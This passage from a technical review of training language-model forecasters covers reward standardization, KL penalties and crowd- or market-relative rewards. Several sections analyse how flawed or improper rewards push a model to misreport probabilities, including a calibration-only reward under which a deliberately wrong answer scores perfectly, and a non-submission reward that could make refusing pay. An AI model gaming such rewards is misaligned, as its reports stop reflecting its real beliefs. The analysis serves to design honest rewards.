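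*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for noisy rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation helps when differences in reward are reliable, but does harm when the rewards are noisy and close together, because it amplifies the noise. In tests of open-ended writing with a learned reward, removing the division improved quality and variety. Removing it made little difference when the rewards were accurate right-or-wrong scores.

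Standardization can also erase information on questions with fixed answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer only if its chance of being right exceeded a target t given in the prompt. A correct answer earned 1, declining earned 0, and a wrong answer earned −t/(1 − t). The penalty was therefore 1 for a target of 50 percent and 9 for 90 percent.

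Suppose half of a group gives the same wrong answer and the other half declines. The centered advantage of the wrong answer is −0.5 with the first target and −4.5 with the second. After dividing by the standard deviation, it is −1 in both cases. A right answer would have had an advantage of +1. The standardized update therefore favors answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50 percent, regardless of the target the user requested.

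The experiments agree with this calculation. With the division, the model declined about equally often at targets of 10, 50 and 90 percent. Without it, a 4-billion-parameter model declined about 19 percent of questions at a target of 10 percent and 49 percent at a target of 90 percent. But removing the division was not enough by itself, because the model again failed to distinguish between the targets when He and colleagues also scaled the rewards down at high targets throughout training.

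### Choosing a replacement

The simplest fix is to subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, and this has the most support from forecasting experiments. RLOO differs from it only by a constant factor, so the choice between them hardly matters. PPO's value network also avoids the distortion, because its reward prediction doesn't depend on the outcome or the report, but it requires training a second model, which brought no measurable benefit in the gene experiments.

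Two other fixes keep some form of division. One divides every centered reward in the batch by a single standard deviation, calculated over all questions. The other adds a large constant to each group's standard deviation. Ye and colleagues show that the tilted target approaches the true probability as this constant grows. The table applies both fixes to Brier rewards when reports for events with a 70 percent chance center on 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The results for the first fix assume that all questions in the batch are alike but have separate outcomes.

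| Method | Target for a 70 percent event |
|---|---|
| Group standard deviation plus 0.000001, as in AlphaBet's standardized runs | 0.845 |
| Group standard deviation plus 0.1 | 0.753 |
| Group standard deviation plus 1 | 0.708 |
| One scale for a batch of 16 questions | 0.712 |
| One scale for a batch of 64 questions | 0.703 |
| Centering only, RLOO or PPO | 0.700 |

A constant of 0.1 is too small here. The target rises with the reports and settles near 0.77 if their spread stays the same. A constant of 1 removes most of the distortion, but only because it makes the divisor nearly the same for every group. Dividing is then almost equivalent to centering with a slightly lower learning rate.

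A shared scale works because one question's outcome has little influence on it. That influence is larger if the batch contains several questions about the same event, since their outcomes are correlated. A shared scale can keep the size of updates steady over a training run, but it does not adapt to individual questions. In Ge and colleagues' math experiments, it did worse than dividing by the group's standard deviation for the smaller model. None of the forecasting experiments above tested it.

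A developer who wants a separate scale for each question could calculate it from both possible outcomes. Because the scoring rule is known, the trainer can work out what each report would have earned if the event had gone the other way. Dividing by the average of σ₁ and σ₀ gives the same divisor for both outcomes and keeps the honest report the best one. For closely clustered reports under the Brier reward, this average equals the standard deviation of the reports themselves. The method is untested, and it would still amplify noise in groups whose reports nearly agree.

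Discarding groups with a small reward spread is more dangerous. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026), which derives the same inverse-spread weighting for image generation, recommends filtering out prompts with low reward variance. In the forecasting example above, a cutoff of 0.05 would discard the question whenever the event happened and keep it otherwise, so the best report would be 0. A filter should instead use the spread of the reports, which does not depend on the outcome.

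Without the division, centered Brier advantages are often around 0.1 instead of around 1, so a KL penalty or any other term in the objective becomes relatively stronger unless the developer rescales it. Centering alone also leaves extreme log penalties at full size, so the limit on reports described earlier is still necessary with the log score.

A model trained with centered but unstandardized rewards may fail to learn the required output format. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. With standardized rewards, 76 percent of its outputs had the correct format. With centering alone, none did, although average accuracy was only about 1 point lower. AlphaBet's centered models did not have this problem, so the risk probably depends on the starting model and the size of the format reward. If the problem occurs,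 a developer can standardize only the format reward and center the forecasting score, because format does not depend on whether the event happens.

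## Setting KL penalties and entropy bonuses

Many training recipes add a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to the objective. The KL penalty grows as the model moves away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The entropy bonus rewards varied output. Both can keep a run stable, but neither depends on whether a forecast is accurate, so both change which report maximizes the objective from the one that a proper scoring rule alone would favor.

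### The report that a KL penalty favors

The KL divergence of a policy π from a reference π_ref is the average of ln(π(o)/π_ref(o)) over responses o drawn from π. For a fixed question and fixed evidence, training with a penalty of strength β maximizes

Σ π(o) · [ S̄(o) − β·ln(π(o)/π_ref(o)) ],

where S̄(o) is the expected score of the forecast in response o. Now define

π*(o) = π_ref(o) · exp(S̄(o)/β) / Z,

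with Z chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term is fixed and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the single best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this short proof. The formula itself is old: *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to statistical physics and control theory, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

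The score depends only on the final number, so every response that ends in the report p gets the same factor, exp(S̄(p)/β). Adding up those responses gives the same formula for reports:

ρ*(p) = ρ_ref(p) · exp(S̄(p)/β) / Z.

At this optimum, the model's forecasts can differ from the reference model's, but the arguments that lead to a given forecast keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model.

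Under the Brier reward, the factor is proportional to exp(−(p − q)²/β), which is a bell curve around the true probability q with variance β/2. If the reference model's reports also follow a bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s, then (ignoring the limits at 0 and 1)

mean report = (s²·q + (β/2)·m) / (s² + β/2).

Suppose an event has a 90 percent chance and the reference model's reports center on 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The log-score column uses a beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as those reports.

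| β | Mean report, Brier reward | Standard deviation of reports, Brier reward | Mean report, log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| 0.005 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| 0.001 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.89 |

With β = 0.01, the penalty adds 0.013 to the expected Brier score. A mean report that is too low accounts for 0.010 of this, and scatter among the reports accounts for the other 0.003. Averaging several forecasts removes only the part due to scatter.

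The KL penalty pulls forecasts toward the reference model's forecast, not toward 50 percent. If the reference model is overconfident, the penalty preserves some of that overconfidence. The pull is stronger when the reference model's forecasts vary less from sample to sample (smaller s). With the Brier score, the trained model's forecast ends up halfway between the reference forecast and the true probability when β = 2s². At β = 0.01, reducing s from 0.1 to 0.05 moves the mean report to 0.70.

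The effect of β also depends on the scale of the reward. AlphaBet's Brier reward runs from −2 to 0, twice the range used here, so the same β would have half the relative effect there.

### When the pull is useful

A KL penalty is sometimes justified, because training uses a limited number of outcomes and the reference model may contain useful information. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence.

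For the log score, this reading can be made exact. Suppose a model gives the same forecast for n comparable questions. Its average log score is 1/n times the log of the joint probability that the forecast assigned to the n outcomes. If β = 1/n, the factor exp(average score/β) equals that probability, and the best policy is the Bayesian posterior over reports. A β of 0.01 therefore suits about 100 comparable questions, and a β of 0.001 suits about 1,000.

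This works only if the reference model's spread of answers is a sensible prior. That spread reflects how much the model's attempts vary, which may have little to do with how wrong the model is. With a fixed β, the pull toward the reference model also stays the same however many questions the developer adds.

### Entropy over reports and entropy over tokens

The entropy of the policy's reports, −Σ ρ(p)·ln ρ(p), is highest when every report is equally likely. Adding β times this entropy to the reward is the same, up to a constant, as applying a KL penalty with weight β against a reference that spreads its reports evenly from 0 to 1, so the formula above applies with a flat ρ_ref.

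For an event with a 2 percent chance and an entropy bonus of β = 0.02, the Brier reward produces reports that follow a bell curve centered on 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Reports can't go below 0, so the curve loses most of its lower half, and the mean report is about 0.09, more than four times the true chance. Under the log score, the same bonus gives a mean of 0.038. For a 50 percent event, the mean under the Brier reward stays at 0.5, but individual reports have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

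The entropy bonus in common training code is a different quantity, which *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) defines as the average entropy of the next-token distribution over all response tokens. In the comparison of five scoring rules, the model trained with the log score wrote an average of 454 tokens per response. If the percentage takes up two tokens, it is about 0.4 percent of an average response, so the model can collect nearly all the bonus by varying its wording.

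Token entropy can also miss variety in the forecasts. Suppose a model writes one of two arguments, each half the time, and one always ends in a forecast of 60 percent and the other in 80 percent. The tokens of the number have zero entropy once the argument is written, although the forecasts differ by 20 percentage points. A developer can check whether the model is exploring by measuring the spread of its forecasts directly.

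### What the terms protect

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) says a KL penalty is usually meant to keep the model's language from drifting and to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward or forgetting earlier skills. Shah and colleagues also found that the penalty can stabilize training on rollouts from an outdated copy of the model.

The second reason is weaker in forecasting, where the reward comes from real outcomes and not from a learned model of human judgment. A small penalty offers little protection when the reward is flawed. Under a reward for calibration alone, which *Beyond Binary Rewards* also tested, the deliberately wrong answer described earlier gets a perfect score, while an honest answer with a 60 percent chance of being right gets an expected −0.24. With β = 0.005, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the wrong answer over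 the honest one by e^48, or about 7 × 10^20. *Beyond Binary Rewards* suggests that a KL penalty might reduce this collapse but says the pressure on accuracy would remain.

In their 2025 Polymarket experiments, Turtel and colleagues used both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, but their centered model still drifted into the mixed languages and gibberish described earlier. This may be partly because they reset the reference to the current policy at the start of each outer iteration, which limits how far the policy can move in each round but not in total. If each round reaches its optimum, it reweights the reports by another factor of exp(S̄/β), so ten rounds at β = 0.01 end where one round at β = 0.001 would.

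The argument for an entropy bonus is that it encourages exploration. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, show why a model that always gives similar numbers is slow to change. In a policy that assigns each report a logit (the raw score that determines how likely the model is to give that report), the gradient for report p is its probability under the policy, ρ(p), times its advantage, so the logits of rare reports hardly change. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening and a model reports only 0.7 or 0.9. If it reports 0.7 half the time, the gradient for that report is 0.01. If it reports 0.7 only 2 percent of the time, the gradient is 0.0008. The simplified update used earlier leaves out this slowdown.

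Wang and colleagues studied confidence in answers to math problems. Before training, three open models gave a confidence below 50 percent in fewer than 5 percent of responses. Training Qwen3-8B with a reward for accuracy and calibration lowered its ECE but did not help it tell right answers from wrong ones. The entropy of the confidence tokens stayed low throughout, and the number of distinct values per question stayed low with it. (The tokens that state the number are therefore more informative than the whole response, at least in that setting.)

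Wang and colleagues addressed this by widening the range of answers before reinforcement learning, using supervised training with equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. This improved calibration and discrimination under five reinforcement learning methods, with similar accuracy. It is more attractive than an entropy bonus because it doesn't permanently alter the objective. But forecasting would need a different source of targets, because theirs depended partly on the model's success rate over 50 attempts at each question, and an event has only one outcome.

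### Published settings

| Training run | Reward | KL penalty β | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, AlphaBet | Brier | 0 | 0 |
| Turtel and colleagues, five scoring rules | One rule per run | 0 | none listed |
| Bereket and Leskovec, gene experiments | Log | 0.001 | none listed |
| Turtel and colleagues, Polymarket questions | Brier | 0.005 at first | 0.001 |
| OpenForecaster, original | Brier, plus accuracy on open-ended questions | 0.005 | none listed |
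| Ye and colleagues, reproduction of OpenForecaster | Brier plus accuracy | 0.005 | 0 |

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles.

In their comparison of five rules, Turtel and colleagues left out the KL penalty because it trades forecast quality against closeness to a reference policy. Their trained models put much more weight on low probabilities than the untrained one did, a shift that the penalty would have resisted. Omitting it did little harm, since almost every response contained a usable forecast. But their runs lasted only 200 steps and trained small add-on matrices (LoRA adapters) instead of the full model, which may itself have limited the drift. AlphaBet trained without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus and also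 produced few unusable forecasts when its rewards were centered.

No published experiment appears to vary β and measure calibration or forecasting accuracy. The runs in the table differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of β. For example, AlphaBet outperformed its reproduction of OpenForecaster, but it also had different questions, a different reward and its own research tools. Shah and colleagues varied β, in one comparison from 0.05 to 1, but they measured accuracy on math problems.

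Such an experiment would need several runs per setting, because the effect of β can be smaller than the variation between runs. If the reference model is off by 10 percentage points with a spread of 0.1, a β of 0.005 adds about 0.0024 to the expected Brier score. The three repeated Brier runs in the five-rule study differed by up to 0.0047 with identical settings. The effect would be easier to detect by checking whether trained forecasts stay closer to the untrained ones as β rises.

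### The same β in different code

Training code estimates the KL divergence from sampled text, and how the estimate is computed and used can matter more than the value of β. Shah and colleagues compared the log ratio, ln(π/π_ref), with an estimator often called low-variance KL, π_ref/π − 1 − ln(π_ref/π). Both equal the KL divergence on average, but only subtracting the log ratio from the reward gives the right average gradient. Adding the log ratio to the loss gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty contributes only noise, and some of those runs became unstable. Training collapsed when low-variance KL was part of the reward. When it is part of the loss, where GRPO puts it, its average gradient is wrong, but training was stable.

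The wrong gradient leads to a different optimum. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that GRPO's penalty multiplies the reference probability by 1/(1 − x) instead of by an exponential, where x is the response's expected advantage divided by β. In the 90 percent example with β = 0.01, centered rewards and large groups, this gives a mean report of about 0.86 instead of 0.80. Their analysis ignores clipping and applies the penalty to whole responses, while most code applies it token by token, so 0.86 is only a rough estimate.

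Standardization changes the size of the penalty much more. Vojnovic and Yun point out that dividing rewards by their standard deviation σ is equivalent to replacing β with β·σ, so the penalty weakens as reports become more similar and σ shrinks. In the earlier example where the Brier rewards had a spread of 0.03 or 0.07 depending on the outcome, the division makes the penalty about 28 times weaker on average, and the target is then the tilted one.

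A forecaster should remove the division, but keeping the old β can then make the KL penalty too strong. Vojnovic and Yun mention 0.04 as the default β in TRL, a popular training library. In the case just described, that value acts like 0.0014 when rewards are standardized. With centering alone, it stays at 0.04, which is enough to hold the forecast for the 90 percent event at 0.70.

### Lowering the penalty during training

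A developer who wants protection early in training can start with a penalty and then lower it. In the simplified update with step size η, each step adds η·S̄(p) to the log probability of report p and removes a fraction η·β of the distance that log probability has already moved from the reference. The next table uses this update to show the effect, with η = 10, no outcome noise and the same 90 percent event under the Brier reward.

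| Penalty over 200 updates | Equivalent constant β at the optimum | Mean report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 for 100 updates, then none | 0.0009 | 0.887 |
| None | 0.0005 | 0.893 |

Dropping the penalty halfway through training recovers nearly all the lost accuracy. The last row shows that even a run without a penalty is still pulled somewhat toward the starting model, because stopping after T updates has the same effect as a penalty of 1/(η·T). Adding an explicit penalty β well below that value changes little.

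If the KL penalty falls during training, the language may start to drift once the penalty is too weak to prevent it. Measuring the KL divergence can help detect this, even in a run that doesn't penalize it. Moving the reports from the reference's 0.6 to a mean of 0.89, with the spread in the first table, requires a divergence of only about 5 nats per response (a nat is the unit of KL with natural logarithms). If the measured divergence is 50 nats, most of the change is in the text rather than the forecasts. Some of that change may be better reasoning, so someone has to read the responses before deciding whether to bring the penalty back.

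## Rewarding forecasts relative to a crowd or market

A KL penalty keeps a forecaster close to the model it started from. A reward can also use outside forecasts, such as a market price or the average forecast on a prediction site. Levy used prices as labels, which trains the model to match the crowd. Developers more often want the model to beat the crowd, but only some ways of rewarding this give the model its highest expected reward for reporting the probability it believes.

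### Subtracting the crowd's score

The simplest relative reward is the model's score minus the crowd's, S(p, y) − S(c, y), where c is the crowd's probability. The crowd's score does not depend on p, so subtracting it shifts the average reward of every report equally. For a 70 percent event with the crowd at 0.8, reports of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 average −0.22, −0.21 and −0.22 under the Brier reward. Subtracting the crowd's score turns these into 0, +0.01 and 0. Gneiting and Raftery state more generally that adding a term independent of the report keeps a rule proper. However, the crowd must not react to the model's report, as it might if the model traded in a thin market.

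Subtracting the crowd's score from the reward has no effect when rewards are centered within a group. Every rollout on a question has the same crowd score, so subtracting the group mean cancels it. GRPO, Dr. GRPO and RLOO therefore produce the same advantages with or without the crowd score.

Subtracting the crowd's score from the model's can reduce noise when the optimizer compares rewards across questions. Such comparisons occur with one rollout per question and a batch-wide average as the baseline, or with PPO, whose value network has no access to the outcome. If the model reports 0.8 for a 70 percent event and the crowd's forecast is 0.7, this subtraction cuts the standard deviation of the Brier reward from 0.275 to 0.092.

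Giving an unusable answer the worst valid score, and subtracting the crowd's score from that as usual, is safer than giving it a reward of 0. A reward of 0 treats the model as having tied with the crowd, so the model would do better by refusing to answer whenever it expected to lose, which could be on most questions early in training.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes two relative scores. The baseline score, which Mantic used to test its model, compares a forecast on a yes-or-no question with a fixed 50 percent instead of a crowd's forecast. It equals 100 × (1 + log₂ of the probability given to the actual outcome), so a forecast of 80 percent scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. The peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question. This is the RLOO advantage under the log score, with other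 people in place of other rollouts.

### Rewarding wins and ratios

A reward of 1 for scoring better than the crowd and 0 otherwise is improper. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 and the crowd's forecast is 0.8. A report of 0.9 beats the crowd whenever the event happens, which is 60 percent of the time, while the honest report of 0.6 beats it only when the event does not happen, which is 40 percent of the time. The reward therefore favors reporting 0.9, even though its expected Brier score of 0.33 is worse than both the crowd's 0.28 and the honest report's 0.24.

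Filtering training data by the same test has a similar effect. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) describes fine-tuning GPT-4 only on outputs that beat the crowd's Brier score. Suppose the crowd's forecast of 0.8 is correct and the model's forecasts are spread evenly from 0.6 to 1. The model's forecasts average 0.8, but those that pass the filter average 0.86, because forecasts above 0.8 beat the crowd four times as often as those below it.

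The paper warns of this overconfidence and describes two precautions. The team discarded forecasts that differed from the crowd's by more than 0.15, then averaged the rest with the crowd's forecast to make the training target. In the example, the first step lowers the average from 0.86 to 0.845, and the second lowers it to about 0.82. The drawback is that the model can learn only small departures from the crowd's forecast.

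Ratios cause a different problem. A skill score measures improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. With the Brier score on a single question, it is

1 − (p − y)² / (c − y)².

The divisor depends on the outcome. With the crowd at 0.8, it is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so an error counts 16 times as much in the first case. The best report satisfies

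odds of p = odds of q × (odds of c)².

For a 70 percent event, this gives odds of 37 to 1, or a report of about 0.97. If the crowd wrongly says 0.3, the best report is also 0.3, so a reward meant to help the model beat the crowd trains it to copy the crowd's mistake. The log version is improper too, with a best report of 0.94 when the crowd says 0.8. *Kairosis* (2024), a paper on combining forecasts, notes that on yes-or-no questions such a score is strictly proper only if the reference is 0.5.

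Dividing one total score by another is less harmful, because each outcome then has little influence on the divisor. If every question in a batch has a true probability of 0.7 and a crowd forecast of 0.8, the forecast that maximizes the expected reward falls to 0.775 with ten independent questions and 0.706 with 100. In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that the incentive to misreport under the Brier skill score disappears as the number of independent forecasts grows. A skill score over a large test set is therefore a reasonable summary, even though its single-question version is a bad reward. *FutureSim* (2026) proves that its own version of a Brier skill score is strictly proper, so the name alone does not show whether a score is proper.

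### Tournaments and prizes

Contests that reward only the top few places create the same incentive as paying for a win. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80 percent chance and one who believes it has a 90 percent chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only when the event does not happen, which she expects 20 percent of the time. If she reports more than 90 percent, she wins whenever it does happen. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games described modeling his rivals' likely entries and then searching for the submission most likely to win a prize.

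In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a tournament to measure the incentive to distort forecasts. A perfect forecaster competed against 30 others on five numerical questions. It finished in the top three 13.46 percent of the time when it forecast honestly, 16.2 percent when it distorted one forecast, and 17.3 percent when it distorted two. With about ten questions, the gain from distorting any one forecast was much smaller.

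Metaculus divides its prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total peer score and pays nothing for negative totals. It calls this "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. The best report also depends on how many points a forecaster has from other questions. If an event has a 70 percent chance and all the rivals say 50 percent, a forecaster with 1,000 points from other questions maximizes the expected square of the total by reporting about 72 percent. A forecaster with only 200 points does best by reporting 99.9 percent, the highest forecast Metaculus accepts.

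Scoring over time can distort forecasts even when forecasters aren't competing. Sempere and Lawsen examined a rule, used on the site Good Judgment Open, that averages the Brier score over the period a question stays open. Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves no. The forecast for the first two weeks determines the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if the event doesn't. The early forecast with the best expected score is therefore 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or 74 percent. A developer who trains on several forecast dates per event would create the same problem by averaging the rewards over the dates that occurred before resolution, but could avoid it by adding them up instead.

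Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic winner can make honesty strictly best for everyone. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters and a proper score R between 0 and 1, forecaster i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − average R of the others).

The probabilities add up to one, and each rises linearly with the forecaster's own score. In the example above, where R is the Brier reward plus 1, the first forecaster expects to win 50.5 percent of the time by honestly reporting 0.8 and 49.4 percent of the time by reporting 0.95. Dividing each score by the sum of all scores would also give valid probabilities, but it would bias reports toward the less likely outcome.

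The drawback is that the best forecaster wins only slightly more often than the rest. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second contest that holds a lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent events, the most accurate forecaster almost always wins the prize. In training, a lottery would only add noise, because the optimizer can use the scores directly. The problem still arises for a developer who trains many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score on a short list of questions.

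### Trading profit

Profit is an obvious reward for a model that will trade. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) reports that researchers already fine-tune language models on trading rewards. Whether profit encourages honest forecasts depends on how the forecast sets the size of the bet. The table compares average rewards for an event that has a 70 percent chance of happening and a market price m of 0.6.

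| Report | Chance of a better Brier score than the price | Profit, one share | Profit, p − m shares | Growth in log wealth, Kelly betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 30% | −0.10 | −0.005 | −0.026 |
| 0.65 | 70% | +0.10 | +0.005 | +0.016 |
| 0.70 | 70% | +0.10 | +0.010 | +0.022 |
| 0.80 | 70% | +0.10 | +0.020 | −0.007 |
| 0.99 | 70% | +0.10 | +0.039 | −0.756 |

When a forecaster buys one share on the favored side, as in Turtel and colleagues' trading simulation, the reward depends only on the choice of side. The honest report maximizes the expected reward, but so does every other report on the same side of the price. The weight function puts all its weight at a single threshold, the price. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives the example of an event with a 60 percent chance, priced at 0.5. A forecast of 0.45 has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 0.9 (0.2625 against 0.33), but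 it loses 0.10 per share on average, while the forecast of 0.9 gains 0.10.

A fixed stake also gives the model nothing to learn from on average in an efficient market. If the price already reflects everything the model could find, a bet on either side earns zero on average, whatever the model reports. The Brier reward could still teach the model to forecast from its own evidence.

Buying p − m shares makes the stake grow with the disagreement with the market, but the average profit, (p − m)(q − m), is linear in p, so the report that maximizes it is 1 if the event is underpriced and 0 if it is overpriced.

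Kelly betting, named after John Kelly's 1956 work, chooses the stake that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show how it leads back to the log score. If p is above m, the bettor stakes a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on the event. With a belief of 0.7 and a price of 0.6, that is a quarter. If the event happens, wealth grows to 0.75 + 0.25/0.6 = 1.167 times its old value, which is exactly 0.7/0.6. If it does not, wealth falls to 0.75 times its old value, which is 0.3/0.4. In general, wealth is multiplied by p/m or (1 − p)/(1 − m), and its logarithm is

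log score of the report − log score of the price.

Rewarding log wealth is therefore the same as rewarding the forecaster's log score minus the crowd's, and it is strictly proper. *KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark for long-run betting, points out that wealth grows on average only if the forecast is closer than the price to the true probability in KL divergence. In the table, a forecaster who says 0.8 is on the right side of the price but still loses money slowly.

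The reward must be the logarithm of wealth, because if it were wealth itself, a report of 1 would average 1.167 times the starting amount and the honest report only 1.042 times. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) finds a related flaw in "gambling scores", which compare forecasts by their winnings against a reference model. When the reference model's probability was five times the true one, these scores ranked forecasts that were too low ahead of the true probability.

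Bettors often stake less than the Kelly amount. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) explains that returns from full Kelly betting vary greatly because the method treats every disagreement with the market as a real advantage. The trading agent in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount for this reason. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a fraction λ of the Kelly amount is the same as full Kelly betting with a belief of λp + (1 − λ)m.

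Betting only a fraction of the Kelly amount is sensible for trading, but the resulting log growth is a bad reward. It would train the forecaster to report p = m + (q − m)/λ, so that the blended belief, rather than the report, matches the forecaster's actual belief. For the 70 percent event priced at 0.6, the best report is 0.8 with half the Kelly amount and 1.0 with a quarter. A developer should train the forecaster on the plain score and reduce the stakes afterward.

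### Market scoring rules

A market scoring rule combines a scoring rule with a market. Hanson (2007) introduced the design in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. A sponsor posts an initial probability, and anyone may replace the current report with their own. Each person receives the score of their report minus the score of the one they replaced. Because the old report is already fixed, someone who reports once does best by reporting honestly.

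Suppose the sponsor starts with a report of 0.5, one person moves it to 0.6, and another moves it to 0.8. Under the log score, they earn 0.18 and 0.29 if the event happens, and lose 0.22 and 0.69 if it does not. The middle report's score cancels in the total, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the scores of the last and first reports, however many people take part. With a starting report of 0.5, the sponsor pays at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

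The same payments can come from trading shares at a changing price. Under the Brier reward, moving the report from m to p is equivalent to buying 2(p − m) shares at an average price halfway between m and p. Moving from 0.5 to 0.7 buys 0.4 of a share at 0.60, which gains 0.16 if the event happens and loses 0.24 if it does not. These amounts equal the Brier reward for 0.7 minus the reward for 0.5. The rising price removes the incentive to buy more than an honest belief justifies, which the fixed price in the table did not.

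A developer could use this idea to reward a model for each revision of a forecast. Training should then credit each report only with its own reward. If the rewards are summed over all dates, the intermediate scores cancel, and the model can report any number before the last date without changing its total.

### Hiding the price from the model

Using a price in the reward is separate from showing it to the model. Under a proper reward, a model that sees the price should use it, which can remove the incentive to do research. If traders have already read the informative article in the earlier example, the price contains the same information, so a model shown the price gains nothing by searching for the article.

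Prices are also hard to improve on. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that in a market of Kelly bettors, the price's total log loss exceeds any participant's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that participant's initial share of the money. For someone who starts with 1 percent, the limit is 4.6 over any number of questions. Real traders do not all bet this way, so the bound may not hold for actual prices.

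In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model without showing it the market price, so that it had to rely on evidence. They used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, and 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. Each question had at least $5,000 in trading volume and a price between 0.10 and 0.90 on the forecast date, which was 7 to 90 days before resolution. In at most ten turns, the model could search the web up to three times, read pages and retrieve data series. Filters blocked prediction-market sites and removed material published after the forecast date.

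Training took one pass through the questions, with 64 questions per step and eight rollouts each. The reward was 1 − (p − y)², and failing to submit a forecast earned 0.55. Unlike the rewards for a missing forecast in the systems described earlier, this is well above the worst valid reward of 0, so a badly overconfident model could have gained by refusing. The model did not learn to refuse. It submitted forecasts for 79 percent of test questions before training and nearly all afterward.

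The test used 265 later questions, again without prices. Unanswered questions counted as a Brier score of 0.25.

| Forecaster | All 265 questions | 104 questions priced from 0.30 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.254 | 0.274 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 | 0.281 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Gemini models | 0.273 to 0.286 | 0.295 to 0.319 |
| Market price | 0.189 | 0.232 |
| Always 50 percent | 0.250 | 0.250 |

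Afifi and colleagues emphasize that the trained model finished ahead of the four commercial models at about 5 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's cost. But all five did slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50 percent, and a model that declined every question would have beaten them. The trained model's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is also too small to be good evidence that it forecasts better. If the two models' forecasts typically differ by 0.15, the formula for outcome noise gives a standard error of about 0.008 on 265 questions, four times the lead.

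The evidence for better calibration is somewhat stronger. ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it also fell by 30 to 40 percent in Afifi and colleagues' other training variants. The comparison is not exact, because ECE covers only submitted forecasts and the untrained model skipped a fifth of the questions. Search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per rollout, probably in part because the trained model made fewer attempts beyond the limit of three.

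When Afifi and colleagues let the models look up market prices, all of them scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189, and none reliably beat the market. Without access to the price, scores worsened by 0.055 to 0.075 for the commercial models and by about 0.04 for the Qwen models, several times more than any training effect in the study. A comparison between forecasters therefore means little unless all of them can see the price or none can.

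Hiding prices during training makes sense when the goal is to teach research or to forecast events that have no market. To forecast a traded event as accurately as possible, the model should see the price when it is deployed, and it has to learn how much weight to give that price. In one published example, the trained model had access to the market tools but never called them. A developer could combine the model's forecast with the price afterward, using weights fitted on resolved questions, or add a stage of training with prices visible. Metaculus similarly hides the crowd's forecast for an initial period on many tournament questions, to stop human forecasters from copying it.

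### Choosing questions by the crowd's forecast

Developers also use prices to select training questions. *Do Your Own Research* filters out events that traders considered nearly settled, using only information from before the outcome. But a model that cannot see the price learns the probability among the questions that passed the filter. Suppose the model gives every question in a set a probability of 0.7, while better-informed traders correctly price half of them at 0.95 and half at 0.45. The filter removes the first half, so training favors a report of 0.45, even though the honest report on unfiltered questions would still be 0.7.

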